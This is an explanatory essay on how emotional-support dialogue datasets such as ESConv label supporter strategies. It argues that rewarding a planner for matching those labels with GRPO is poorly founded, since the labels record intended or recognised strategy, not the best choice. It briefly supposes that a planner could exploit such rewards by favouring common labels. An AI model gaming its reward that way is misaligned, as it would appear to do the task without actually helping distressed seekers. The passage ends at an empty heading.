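# Helping-skills strategy labels as rewards for planning emotional-support dialogue

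## Emotional support, helping skills and rewards in training

An emotional-support dialogue system is a program that converses by text with a person in distress and tries to reduce their distress. The person seeking support is called the seeker, and the person or system offering it is called the supporter. Research on these systems has grown fast. In *Before and After ChatGPT*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) counted 146 technical studies of AI dialogue systems for mental health between 2020 and May 2024, with 9 from 2020 and 62 from 2023. Over the same years, developers moved from small models built for one task, such as recognising an emotion, to large language models, the general-purpose text generators behind products like ChatGPT.

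A model can write fluently and still support someone badly, for example by giving advice before the person has explained the problem, or by continuing to sympathise when they need help deciding what to do. Many developers therefore have the system choose a strategy (the kind of help the next turn should give, such as a question, reassurance or a suggestion) before it writes the reply. Much of this work relies on ESConv, a 2021 English dataset of support conversations in which every supporter utterance has a strategy label naming the strategy the supporter used. Some recent training methods reward a system for choosing the strategy that ESConv records. These methods assume that what one supporter did is what a good supporter would do, and their value depends on how far that assumption holds.

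### Hill's three stages

The strategies come from counsellor training. Clara Hill, a psychologist at the University of Maryland, developed a model for teaching beginners to help. It is made up of helping skills, which are types of response, such as an open question or a restatement, that a helper can practise one at a time and then use deliberately in a session. Earlier, in the 1940s, Carl Rogers argued that a helper should act as a sounding board so that clients could hear themselves, and several training programmes of the 1960s to 1980s broke that kind of listening into teachable parts.

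*Training Undergraduate Students to Use Insight Skills* (Hill, Spangler and colleagues, 2014) describes three stages of helping. In the exploration stage, the helper builds a relationship and gets the client to tell their story, using open questions, restatements, reflections of feelings and disclosures of the helper's own feelings. In the insight stage, the helper offers a new perspective through challenges, interpretations and immediacy. A challenge points out a discrepancy in the client's views, such as when a student calls an exam unimportant but lies awake over it. An interpretation suggests possible underlying reasons, and immediacy means talking openly about the relationship between helper and client. In the action stage, the helper supports changes such as new behaviour or a decision by offering information, direct guidance and accounts of strategies the helper has used.

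Insight skills are the hardest to teach because they build on the exploration skills, and interpretation also requires some knowledge of theories of psychopathology and psychotherapy. Hill and colleagues review an earlier study of undergraduates in which trainees' confidence rose while they learned exploration skills, fell while they learned insight skills, and was highest after they learned action skills.

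Hill teaches students that a variety of skills can serve different goals and that how a helper carries out a skill is crucial, rather than teaching the model as a set of rules for which skill comes next. Both points make skill names a problematic training target, because a name identifies which skill the helper used but not how well they used it.

### How the stages changed for dialogue systems

In *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) built ESConv on an adapted version of Hill's model, which they call the ESC Framework (for Emotional Support Conversation). The framework is meant for the support that friends, relatives or peers give each other, and the supporters in ESConv were crowdworkers who had passed a tutorial. It keeps Hill's exploration and action stages but replaces insight with comforting, defined as support through empathy and understanding.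 Liu, Zheng and colleagues made this change because insight usually means reinterpreting a person's behaviour and feelings, which they judged difficult and risky for supporters without much experience. For the same reason, they left out skills such as challenging, which they thought usually takes professional experience. As in Hill's model, the order of the stages isn't fixed and depends on the seeker's needs.

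Liu and colleagues took seven strategies from the remaining skills and added an eighth, Others, for everything else. The definitions below paraphrase theirs, and the examples are also theirs, some shortened.

| Strategy | What the supporter does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks for information that helps the seeker spell out the problem, ideally with an open question | "Can you talk more about your feelings at that time?" |
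| Restatement or Paraphrasing | Puts the seeker's statements more concisely, so that the situation becomes clearer | "It sounds that you feel like everyone is ignoring you." |
| Reflection of Feelings | Names and describes what the seeker feels | "I understand how anxious you are." |
| Self-disclosure | Shares a similar experience or emotion to show empathy | "I also don't know what to say to strangers." |
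| Affirmation and Reassurance | Affirms the seeker's strengths and abilities, and encourages | "You've done your best and I believe you will get it!" |
| Providing Suggestions | Suggests ways to change without telling the seeker what to do | "Could you try to take a few deep breaths?" |
| Information | Gives facts, opinions or resources, or answers a question | "getting enough sleep before an exam can help students perform better" |
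| Others | Exchanges pleasantries, or gives support that fits no other row | "I am glad to help you!" |

The adaptation was cautious, and probably sensible for crowdworkers. But a system that chooses among these eight strategies cannot choose a challenge or an interpretation, even when the seeker needs one. Those skills were left out because the supporters in 2021 were crowdworkers, not because of any finding that the skills fail to help. *Constructing and applying a multi-turn psychological support dialogue corpus*, which describes a Chinese dataset, uses a different list of six strategies from an earlier Chinese collection, including Interpretation.

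That same work attributes the sequence of exploration, comfort and action to Hill herself. *A Multistage Fine-Tuning and Empathy Alignment Approach* correctly presents the sequence as an adaptation of Hill's theory to everyday support. The misattribution matters a little, because Hill's name gives the labels an authority that belongs to her own model, whose middle stage is insight.

### One conversation, turn by turn

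Liu and colleagues print a short conversation with its labels. The seeker is a student whose school has closed because of the pandemic. Before the chat, the student rates the intensity of their anxiety as 5 out of 5, then begins by telling the supporter how frustrating things are.

The supporter begins by asking why (labeled Question), and the student explains that the closure came without warning. The supporter calls the situation upsetting and commends the student for coping with it (Affirmation and Reassurance), then says in a second message that the same thing would have frustrated them too (Self-disclosure). The student says this helps, but is also worried because nobody knows what will happen to the final exams. The supporter says they can see how that would be frustrating (Restatement or Paraphrasing) and asks whether the student has thought of talking to parents or a close friend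 (Providing Suggestions). The student thanks the supporter and plans to take some action that week, and the supporter signs off with a friendly message (Others). Afterwards the student reports an intensity of 2.

Conversations in this framework typically move from asking to comforting to suggesting. *TransESC* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives another ESConv example, about a breakup, that goes from Question through Reflection of Feelings to Providing Suggestions.

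The labels in the school conversation are less clear-cut than the table suggests. The sentence about seeing how the student would be frustrated is labeled Restatement, but it names a feeling, so Reflection of Feelings would fit the framework's definitions at least as well. The suggestion about parents is phrased as a question. When the student first mentioned the closure, a different supporter might reasonably have asked what worried the student most before offering comfort. The drop from 5 to 2 doesn't settle these questions, because it applies to the whole conversation. We can't tell from it which of the supporter's six messages helped, or whether six others would have helped more.

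### The planner

The planner is the part of a system that chooses the next strategy. In reinforcement learning terms, it is a policy, a rule that takes in the current situation and assigns each available action a probability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as the simplest case. The situation is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and a policy might be to turn it on below 70°F. For a planner, the situation *s* is the conversation so far, and each action *a* is one of the eight strategies. The policy π(*a* | *s*) might give Question a probability of 0.4, Reflection of Feelings 0.3, and the other six strategies a combined 0.3.

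Developers build planners in two main ways. Liu and colleagues trained one model to produce a marker for the strategy and then the reply, so that the probability of the whole turn is a product:

P(strategy, reply | conversation) = P(strategy | conversation) × P(reply | conversation, strategy)

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, made the planner a separate, small language model. The planner picks a strategy, the system turns the strategy's name into a written instruction, and a large language model follows that instruction to write the reply. A developer can therefore retrain the planner without changing the large model.

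### Learning from examples and learning from rewards

Supervised training is the older way to teach a planner. The developer shows it a conversation up to a supporter turn, along with the reference label, which is the strategy the dataset records for that turn. The usual measure of error, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the planner gave the reference label. If the label is Question and the planner gave it a probability of 0.2, the error is 1.61; at 0.5 it is 0.69. Training adjusts the model to reduce this error. Since the eight probabilities add up to one, raising the probability of Question lowers that of the other strategies, including any that would have served the seeker just as well.

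In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer needs a way to score answers but does not need example answers for the model to imitate. Systems often combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Deng and colleagues first train their planner on human labels because this speeds up the later reinforcement learning stage, although they expect learning from a fixed set of dialogues to give a suboptimal policy.

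Several recent support systems use a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a language model for mathematics. The reward of a single answer means little until there is something to compare it with, and an older method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO saves that cost. The model writes a group of answers to the same question (64 in the mathematics work), and the group's average reward serves as the standard. Each answer's score, its advantage, is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

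advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a planner writes six answers to one conversation, and two of them earn a reward of 1 while four earn 0. The mean is 0.33 and the standard deviation 0.47, so each successful answer gets an advantage of +1.41 and each of the others −0.71. Training then makes the successful answers more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on how far each update can go. If all six answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the planner learns nothing from the conversation. Lambert notes that developers of models for mathematics often remove problems that a model always or never solves for this reason.

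Nothing in this procedure tests whether the reward was deserved. GRPO will push a planner towards whatever the scoring rule favours.

### What a reward can check

An outcome reward scores the final result, and a process reward scores a single step along the way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes the trade-off between them for models that reason in steps. Outcome rewards are easy to collect when a program can verify the answer, but they are sparse and don't show which step caused the success or failure. Process rewards give feedback more often, but they are harder to collect and easier for a model to exploit if the developer has specified them badly.

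In mathematics, both kinds have an objective basis. A program can compare the final answer with the correct one, and a checker can find an error in a single step, such as 17 × 3 = 41, without reading the rest of the solution. Lambert points out that the step labels used in this field record whether a step is correct, not whether it leads towards the answer.

Rewards have a much weaker basis in emotional support. The natural outcome reward is lower distress at the end of the conversation, but only the seeker can report that, and a developer cannot repeat the conversation under the same conditions with one message changed. Deng and colleagues call the outcome of planning in such dialogues subjective, and they use a language model to score simulated conversations. Process rewards face a deeper problem, because reassuring a worried student is not correct or incorrect in the way a multiplication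 is. There is very little to check about such a step apart from where it leads.

The dataset's label fills the gap. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, train a support model with GRPO and include a strategy reward of this form:

reward = 1 if the chosen strategy equals the reference label, and 0 otherwise

A match reward is any process reward that is high when the chosen strategy equals the reference label. The design comes from training models on mathematics, where a reward of 1 for agreeing with an answer key has worked very well. An answer key is justified in mathematics because anyone can redo the calculation, whereas an ESConv label records the strategy a supporter picked from a list of eight during a chat. Developers have alternatives to match rewards. *ESCRAG-R1* (2026) also trains on ESConv with GRPO, but takes its rewards from a learned model.

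A match reward produces better support only if four conditions are met, and any one can fail while the other three hold.

1. The label records a sound choice. The supporter may have chosen well, or in haste, or may have written a message that belongs under a different name.
2. Other competent supporters would make the same choice. If half of them would reflect the seeker's feelings at that point and half would ask a question, a reward of 1 or 0 penalises half of good practice. Hill's view that skills are not for rigid application gives some reason to expect such cases.
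3. A reward for matching teaches the choice. The planner has to pick up when a strategy fits, and it could instead raise its average reward by favouring the labels that turn up most often.
4. Making the choice helps the seeker. A strategy name leaves out the wording and the warmth of the message, so a planner could match every label in ESConv and still leave people feeling no better.

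## What a strategy label records

A match reward is only as good as the choice behind each label, and a strategy label can mean three things. For example, a supporter might write "Have you tried talking to your manager?" to someone who dreads going to work.

The label may name the *intended strategy*, meaning what the supporter set out to do before writing. Two supporters could then type the same seven words but choose different labels. One who wanted to know what the seeker had already tried would choose Question, while one who wanted the seeker to have that talk would choose Providing Suggestions.

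It may instead name the *recognised function*, which is what a reader thinks the finished message is doing. Most readers would probably take the sentence as a suggestion, because people often soften advice by phrasing it as a question. But the reading can depend on context. The message looks like advice if the seeker has just run out of ideas, and like a request for information if the supporter goes on to ask how the manager reacted.

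Or the label may name the *best choice*, the strategy that would have helped this seeker most at this moment. If the manager is the person who humiliates the seeker in meetings, the best choice may have been Reflection of Feelings, regardless of whether the supporter meant to ask or to advise.

A match reward scores the planner as if every label were the best choice. The ESConv labels record the intended strategy, as Liu and colleagues' collection method shows.

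### How the ESConv labels came about

Liu and colleagues recruited crowdworkers for both sides of the chat. Applicants for the supporter role took a tutorial of eleven short tasks, one for each of the three stages and eight strategies. Each task paired a conversation excerpt with a quiz question. Of 5,449 applicants, 425 passed (7.8%). The test was demanding, but it measured whether people understood the framework, not whether they could help anyone.

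The supporters were therefore trained peers and behaved as such. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026), which compares real and synthetic counselling dialogues, notes that self-disclosure and small talk are common in peer support but that professional counselling norms discourage them. In ESConv, Self-disclosure accounts for more than 9% of the labels, and Others, which includes pleasantries, for about 18%. A planner trained on these labels will learn peers' habits, which may suit a companion app better than a counselling service.

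Before each chat, the seeker chose a problem from five options and an emotion from seven, rated the emotion's intensity from 1 to 5, and described the situation. The problem was current in 75.2% of the conversations and came from the seeker's earlier experience in the rest. The supporter began without knowing the seeker's state.

The supporter then had to select a strategy for each message, based on the conversation so far, before writing text that carried it out. Liu and colleagues encouraged supporters who wanted to combine strategies to send several messages. The label therefore records one person's decision, made before the message was written and without knowing how the seeker would respond. In this respect ESConv suits the training of planners rather well, since a planner also has to choose before seeing a reply. Lee and colleagues liken the procedure to the way trained counsellors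 select strategies from context. The order of the steps is similar, but the supporters did not have a trained counsellor's expertise.

The label should be treated with some caution even as a record of the supporter's intention. The interface made supporters pick a strategy before writing a message, but they could easily have thought of a sentence first and then looked for the strategy that fitted it. They also had little time to deliberate, since an average conversation had about 30 messages in 22.6 minutes, or roughly 45 seconds per message, including reading and typing. A message can also drift from the chosen strategy, which may be why the sentence about the student's frustration in the school conversation was labelled Restatement or Paraphrasing.

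After every two supporter messages, the seeker rated their helpfulness from one to five stars. Average ratings rose over the three phases of the conversation, from 4.03 to 4.30 to 4.44. These ratings are the closest thing in ESConv to evidence about the best choice of strategy, but each one covers two messages together, including their wording, and no seeker rated the message that the supporter might have sent instead. The ratings are also mostly favourable, with about 80% of the 6,213 at four or five stars and only 4% at one or two.

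Liu and colleagues collected 2,472 conversations and dropped those that the seeker had not finished or that had fewer than 16 messages, which left 1,342. An automatic rule then checked each one. On the supporter's side, a conversation had to meet at least three of four criteria:

- the seeker's emotion intensity fell by at least one point
- the seeker rated the supporter's understanding at 3 or more out of 5
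- the seeker rated the relevance of the messages at 4 or more out of 5
- the supporter's messages averaged at least eight words

The seeker's messages had to average at least six words. Reported improvement also counted towards acceptance, but a conversation could qualify without it. In all, 1,053 conversations qualified. Liu and colleagues reviewed 130 that had qualified without reported improvement and found that most of these seekers had read the intensity scale backwards. They corrected the scores using the star ratings and written survey answers, and kept 92% of the 130.

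All of these criteria apply to whole conversations, and none concerns strategies. A badly timed suggestion in an otherwise kind and relevant chat went into the dataset with its label, and a match reward now counts that label as the right answer.

### What the correction stage establishes

Liu and colleagues asked newly qualified supporters to review the strategy labels on conversations already collected and to revise them where necessary. These reviewers covered 2,545 utterances, or 17.1% of all supporter utterances. Where more than 75% of the reviewers disagreed with a label, Liu and colleagues examined it themselves, and they revised 139 labels.

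The share of wrong labels can't be calculated by dividing 139 by 2,545 (about 5%), because a label got a second look only if more than 75% of its reviewers rejected it. With four reviewers, all four would have had to reject it. A label that half of the reviewers would have changed stayed as it was. Liu and colleagues also do not report how many reviewers saw each utterance, how many labels met the threshold, or whether the 2,545 utterances were a random sample. Without this information, the error rate can't be estimated for the reviewed labels, let alone for the other 82.9%.

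The review stage removed some labels that nearly all the reviewers who saw them thought were wrong, but this doesn't show that the reviewers would have chosen the remaining labels themselves.

Correcting an intention is also odd, because the reviewers had not made the choice themselves. They were reading the finished message, so they could judge only its recognised function. A supporter who meant to restate but ended up naming a feeling still intended a restatement. The 139 revised labels therefore record recognised function, unlike the labels around them, which record the intended strategy. They make up less than 1% of the original dataset, too few to matter much in training. But the review stage suggests that Liu and colleagues expected the intended strategy and the recognised function to match, and they did not measure how often they do.

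The paper reports no agreement coefficient for the strategy labels. An appendix gives an average kappa (a measure of agreement that subtracts the agreement expected by chance) of 0.576, which Liu and colleagues calculated while tuning the automatic filter. Three trained annotators judged whether each of 100 conversations provided effective emotional support, and comparing the filter's classifications with each annotator's judgments gave kappas of 0.545, 0.659 and 0.525. These figures don't measure how often two supporters would choose the same strategy at the same point in a conversation.

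### Why the counts differ

Papers that use ESConv give different sizes for it, mostly for harmless reasons. The 2021 paper describes 1,053 conversations with 14,855 supporter utterances. The CoAI Group at Tsinghua University later added 247 conversations, bringing the total to 1,300, according to its release notes, *Emotional-Support-Conversation* (2021). Of the added conversations, 95 cover seven new topics, including sleep problems and alcohol abuse, and the other 152 cover the original five topics.

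*Beyond Feeling Better* (2026), a study of whether emotional dialogue helps people cope over time, reports 18,376 labeled supporter utterances in the larger release. The mix of strategies in that release is close to that of the first collection. For example, Question makes up 20.7% of the labels, compared with 20.9% in the first collection. The figures for the correction stage come from the 2021 paper and describe only the first 1,053 conversations.

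Researchers count fewer supporter turns when they merge consecutive messages. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) counts 15,325 supporter turns in the same 1,300 conversations, and 17.7% of them contain two or more strategies. Most of these have two, 256 have three, and 34 have more. In the school conversation, the supporter sent praise and a self-disclosure back to back, so the reference label for the merged turn is an ordered list of two strategies, Affirmation and Reassurance followed by Self-disclosure. A developer who bases the reward on only one of them leaves out half of what the supporter decided to do.

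### Labels that readers add afterwards

In other datasets, the person who labels the message is not the person who wrote it. *PsyQA* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2021) contains about 22,000 questions and 56,000 answers from a Chinese mental health platform. The answers are long, and trained volunteers or professional counsellors wrote most of them. Nine trained workers labelled the highest-voted answers to 4,012 sampled questions, marking stretches of one or more sentences with one of six strategies from Hill's system, or as Others if no strategy fitted. Psychology professionals supervised the labelling by correcting 100 practice examples, and the workers kept practising until they got nearly everything right.

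The people who wrote the PsyQA answers never picked a strategy from a list, so a label can only record the function that a worker recognised in a passage. The workers could also read the whole answer, including what came after the passage they were labelling, whereas a planner in the middle of a conversation has only the dialogue so far.

Sun and colleagues checked the labels more openly than Liu and colleagues did. Two graduate students of clinical psychology reviewed 200 labeled answers, with 1,616 labels, and marked the incorrect ones. At least one student accepted 98.0% of the labels, and both accepted 87.6%. Sun and colleagues take the higher figure as a sign of reliability, but it is just as informative that the students disagreed on about one label in ten, and on 14% of the Interpretation labels. The students were also judging labels that someone else had attached, and it is easier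 to accept a reasonable label than to choose the same one independently. The figures show that most labels are defensible, but not that each is the only defensible one.

Chu, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multimodal Emotional Support Conversation Systems*, built a dataset called MESC from the television drama *In Treatment*, which follows a psychotherapist and his patients. GPT-3.5, a language model since replaced by much stronger ones, first labelled the emotions and strategies with about 25% accuracy. Three graduate students who specialise in emotional support research then watched the video clips, considering faces, gestures and voices as well as words. Two checked each item, and the third settled disagreements. They calibrated over 83% of the strategy labels by hand.

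In MESC, the intended strategy is missing and hard to define, because scriptwriters wrote the therapist's lines and an actor delivered them, and neither was trying to help a real person. The students could only label how the scene looked to a trained viewer. Interpretation, which ESConv leaves out, is the most common label in MESC, with 26% of the therapist's utterances. Advisement has under 5%, while suggestions make up about 16% of the ESConv release. Some of that gap comes from different lists and definitions, and some no doubt from what makes good television. But anyone who treats the recorded strategy as the right one has to say whose practice it came from.

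A reader can also relabel ESConv. *Beyond Feeling Better* codes 300 of its supporter utterances, drawn equally from the early, middle and late parts of conversations. Each label is defined by the dominant communicative function of the main clause, not by the strategy the supporter selected. The coding uses up to two preceding seeker messages as context and ten functions, including exploration, problem solving, social connection, and validation and comfort. Under this scheme, the sentence about the manager might count as exploration or as problem solving.

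### Labels that a language model chooses

Labelling by hand is slow, and language models did most of the work for two larger datasets. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Building Emotional Support Chatbots in the Era of LLMs*, created ExTES by prompting ChatGPT to write complete conversations. They began with 87 conversations from existing datasets and the web, whose text and labels they had corrected by hand. ChatGPT used these as examples to produce about 1,000 more, which then also served as examples. ExTES has 11,177 conversations and 16 strategies, and the calls to the model cost about $210.

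ChatGPT wrote both sides of each ExTES conversation and the strategy labels together, so each label is the model's description of text it was producing. Zheng and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of the conversations needed human adjustment, sometimes because a strategy was missing or wrong. This low rate could mean that the labels are good or that reviewers let plausible ones pass. The later quality ratings don't settle which, because they cover qualities such as helpfulness and coherence, not whether each label fits its message.

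In *SweetieChat*, Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2024) separated choosing a strategy from writing the reply. Their dataset, ServeForEmo, has 3,757 conversations between a simulated seeker and a simulated supporter, with a third model, the "strategy counselor", choosing the strategy for each supporter turn. They first tried GPT-4o as the counselor in 100 conversations and found that it heavily favored reassurance and suggestions, so they trained a smaller Llama model to choose strategies using the labels in ESConv. GPT-4o then wrote each reply using the chosen strategy.

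As in ESConv, the counselor in ServeForEmo chooses a strategy before writing a response. But it learned to predict which strategy an ESConv supporter would have selected, so the new labels can inherit weaknesses in the original ones. The two sets of labels also differ in distribution, with Affirmation and Reassurance making up 25.3% of labels in ServeForEmo and 15.4% in ESConv.

The replies do not always follow the assigned strategy. Ye and colleagues list this as a limitation of the dataset, and it happens in their example conversation, about a student who overslept and missed an exam. Under Reflection of Feelings, the supporter writes "oh, dear, how are you now?", which names no feeling and asks a question. Under Information, the supporter says that new habits are hard at first but that the student will find a routine, which is closer to reassurance. Later users of the dataset can overlook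 this problem. In *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support*, Vimaleswar, Sahu and colleagues (2025) trained a smartphone app on both ESConv and ServeForEmo, and they describe the replies in ServeForEmo as consistent with the chosen strategy.

| Dataset | Who writes the supporter's words | Who chooses the label, and when | What the label records |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | Crowdworkers in live chats | The same crowdworker, before writing | Intended strategy |
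| PsyQA | Volunteers and counsellors answering posts | Trained workers, afterwards | Recognised function |
| MESC | Scriptwriters of a television drama | Graduate students, after a first pass by GPT-3.5 | Recognised function |
| ExTES | ChatGPT | ChatGPT, along with the text | A model's description of its own text |
| ServeForEmo | GPT-4o | A model trained on ESConv, before the reply | A prediction of an ESConv supporter's intended strategy |

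None of the five records the best choice. To identify it, someone would have to compare the strategies available to the supporter at one point in a conversation, by asking experienced helpers or by observing what each choice leads to. Ye and colleagues come closest. Three master's students rated how appropriate the counselor's strategies were in 50 conversations, and the average was 4.61 out of 5. But the students scored each conversation as a whole, and a better strategy may have been available even when the counselor's choice was appropriate.

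### The purpose behind a strategy

Even an accurate record of the intended strategy leaves out why the supporter chose it. In *IntentionESC*, Zhang, Wang and Jin (2025) say this is what emotional-support systems lack. They use "intention" for the supporter's goals, motivations and expectations, which underlie the strategy. When someone has lost their job, a supporter who wants them to feel understood may offer reassurance, while one who wants to solve the problem quickly may go straight to advice.

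Zhang and colleagues adapted a list of therapists' intentions that Hill and a colleague had compiled, and kept 12, such as clarifying, instilling hope and giving information. An intention can be linked to several strategies, and a strategy to several intentions. For example, one supporter in ESConv asks "What makes you anxious about walking home late?", which is labelled Question. The scheme allows five purposes for such a question: to clarify something vague, to refocus a rambling conversation, to help the seeker recognise a feeling, to let the seeker relieve tension by talking, or to get facts. These purposes call for different follow-ups. A supporter who wanted facts can move on once the seeker has answered, whereas one who wanted the seeker to relieve tension should probably let them keep talking. A planner that learns only to output Question at this point has not learned which of the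 five purposes to pursue.

Nobody asked the supporters about their purposes at the time, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 infer them afterwards. The model narrows Question down to one of three kinds of open question, a fixed table lists the purposes that go with the strategy, and GPT-4 uses the conversation to write a statement of intention. In the walk-home example, its inference that the supporter wanted facts about what triggers the anxiety is reasonable. But because the list of candidate purposes comes from the ESConv label, the inferred purpose isn't independent evidence that the label was right. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the existing labels may bias the intentions.

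### One sentence across the datasets

Several of these datasets contain sentences similar to the one about the manager, but with different labels. The question about talking to parents in the school conversation is labeled Providing Suggestions. This seems to be typical of ESConv, because Liu and colleagues found "have you" and "talk to" among the five phrases most strongly associated with that strategy, while "do you" and "are you" are associated with Question. In ServeForEmo, a message asking whether the student has considered talking to a professor has the same label, Providing Suggestions. In ExTES, "Have you considered trying relaxation techniques" begins the model example of a strategy called Suggest Options. But in an example from Zhang and colleagues, one of their trained models writes "Have you tried talking to her about this?" under the heading of an open question about action.

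Both treatments are reasonable. The first labels the sentence by its function and the second by its form, and either could match what a particular supporter intended. This becomes a problem when the reward accepts only one label. A planner that chooses Question and a planner that chooses Providing Suggestions could lead to the seeker seeing the same message, yet at most one of them would get the match reward.

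The best choice can differ from the label more sharply than that. Zhang and colleagues print a conversation in which the seeker's partner has been silent for two weeks after an argument. The supporter in ESConv restated the situation and asked whether that was correct, while their model asked what might have caused the partner to cut off contact. They list the supporter's message as the "groundtruth" but prefer the model's reply because it prompts deeper reflection and is more proactive. This is a single judgement about their own system, and it is open to challenge because speculating about a silent partner's motives could make the seeker feel worse. But if they are right, a match reward would have given the better reply no credit.

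## What annotators disagree about, and how disagreement is measured

When two people give the same supporter message different labels, one of them may have made a mistake, the message may fit both labels, or the two may have different ideas about how to support someone. A match reward treats these cases the same, giving 1 to one label and 0 to the other. How much this matters depends on how often people disagree and what they disagree about. Measuring disagreement takes some care, because even people who label at random agree some of the time.

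### Agreement beyond chance

The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which compares the agreement two annotators reached with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, and a negative value means less.

The expected agreement depends on how common each label is. *Improving Multi-turn Emotional Support Dialogue Generation with Lookahead Strategy Planning* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the share of each strategy in ESConv after changing some of the categories, for reasons explained below. Suppose two annotators assign labels at random without reading the messages, but each uses every label as often as it occurs in the dataset. The chance that both call a given message a Question is then 0.2177 × 0.2177, or 4.74%. The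 right-hand column shows the results of the same calculation for the other categories.

| Category, as adapted by Cheng and colleagues | Share of utterances | Chance that both annotators pick it |
|---|---|---|
| Providing Suggestions or Information | 22.02% | 4.85% |
| Question | 21.77% | 4.74% |
| Affirmation and Reassurance | 16.13% | 2.60% |
| Self-disclosure | 9.34% | 0.87% |
| Greetings | 8.72% | 0.76% |
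| Reflection of Feelings | 8.05% | 0.65% |
| Others (unlabelled) | 7.49% | 0.56% |
| Restatement or Paraphrasing | 6.46% | 0.42% |

The chances add up to about 15.4%. If two real annotators with these label frequencies agree on 60 messages out of 100, their kappa is (0.60 − 0.154) / (1 − 0.154), or 0.53. Their agreement is 44.6 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 84.6.

*Immediate Effects of Counselor Interventions on Client Verbal and Covert Behaviors* (Lee, 2007), a doctoral thesis on counselling sessions, cites a common convention for reading the result, in which 0.40 to 0.60 is fair, 0.60 to 0.75 is good, and anything above 0.75 is excellent. By that standard, 0.53 is fair.

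Kappa in this form counts every disagreement equally. Confusing Restatement with Reflection of Feelings counts as much as confusing Restatement with Providing Suggestions, although a seeker might barely notice the first difference and would surely notice the second. Kappa also can't show whether an annotator was careless or was careful but had a different view of what the message does, so one has to look at the disagreements themselves to find out.

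### Slips and blurred boundaries

A slip is a label the annotator would take back on a second look. For example, a supporter might write "How long have you felt like this?" and pick Others by accident, which is clearly a mistake under any theory of support. Some of the 139 labels that Liu and colleagues revised in ESConv were probably slips.

Cheng and colleagues found more mislabelled messages in the Others category. About half of the messages there were pleasantries, which they identified with a text search, checked by hand, and moved to a new category called Greetings. Many of the remaining messages belonged under one of the named strategies, but rather than relabel them, Cheng and colleagues treated everything left in Others as unlabelled and excluded it when training their planner. These remaining messages make up 7.49% of the total. That figure isn't an error rate, because Others legitimately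 includes support that fits no other category. It also doesn't measure labelling errors among the seven named strategies.

Annotators can avoid slips by taking more care, but this helps less when the definitions allow two labels. Cheng and colleagues found that Providing Suggestions and Information were often hard to tell apart. One supporter asks whether the seeker has thought of contacting a debt relief programme, and adds that such programmes can reduce debt substantially. The label is Providing Suggestions, but half of the message is information. Another supporter asks whether the seeker could reframe how they look at their clients' financial situation. This looks like a suggestion, but the label is Information.

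Cheng and colleagues merged the two strategies, which made the combined category the largest in the table. Merging never lowers raw agreement, since two annotators who agreed before still agree afterwards. But a planner trained on the merged label no longer learns the difference between telling someone that debt relief exists and encouraging them to apply for it.

Hill's own coding system had a similar problem because its Information category, like ESConv's, included both facts and the counsellor's opinions. Instead of merging categories, Lee split this one into Objective Information and Subjective Information, reasoning that the two might affect a client differently. Subjective Information then became one of the five categories that Lee's judges found hardest to apply. Finer categories can capture more of what a helper did, but annotators may use them less consistently, so a higher kappa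 after merging doesn't mean that the labels have become more informative.

### Turns that do several things

Annotators can also disagree because they have to give one label to a turn that uses several strategies. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* includes an ESConv turn in which the supporter talks about their own struggles and how they coped, affirms the seeker's feelings, and ends with a question. If limited to one label each, one annotator could correctly choose Self-disclosure, another Affirmation and Reassurance, and a third Question.

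Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn*, found that 2,525 of the 13,767 supporter responses in ESConv (18.3%) use more than one strategy, and one uses seven. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* reports a similar overall share, 17.7%.

Bai and colleagues found 258 distinct sequences of strategies, or 193 if neighbouring messages with the same strategy count as one. An annotator who labels whole turns therefore has far more than eight possible answers, and two annotators who broadly agree about what the supporter is doing can still differ over where one strategy stops and the next begins.

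Requiring two lists to match exactly is a harsh test. Bai and colleagues also use the Levenshtein ratio, which gives partial credit:

ratio = 1 − (number of edits needed to turn one list into the other / length of the longer list)

An edit adds, removes or replaces one strategy. Suppose one annotator lists Self-disclosure, Affirmation and Reassurance, and Question, while another lists only the last two. The lists differ by one edit and the longer one has three entries, so the ratio is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, whereas an exact-match test would give zero. Bai and colleagues use the ratio to compare a model's strategies with those in the dataset, but it would work equally well for comparing two annotators. Unlike kappa, it does not correct for chance agreement.

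Another solution is to require a single label and give annotators rules for choosing it. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) did this in *RESCUE-BENCH* for 191 clips from documentary-style recordings of couple and family therapy. They had a language model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, draft the labels and instructed it to choose the "MAIN FUNCTION" of a therapist's turn, "not every plausible function". The instructions also cover conflicts between particular labels. For example, a turn that brings a sidelined partner back into the conversation normally counts as *counterbalance*, but as *safeguard* if its main purpose is to protect that partner from being shamed or overwhelmed. When a broad label and a specific one both fit, the model should choose the specific one.

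Rules like these make labelling more consistent, and a benchmark with one correct answer per turn needs rules of this kind, but the label then omits whatever else the turn did. Hu and colleagues also excluded turns for which the annotators could not determine a clear strategy, so the remaining turns are probably easier to agree about than therapy in general. Three PhD-level annotators checked the drafts against the video, so, as with PsyQA, the reviewers were judging existing labels. The account of this review gives no agreement figure for the strategies.

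### Differences over what to do next

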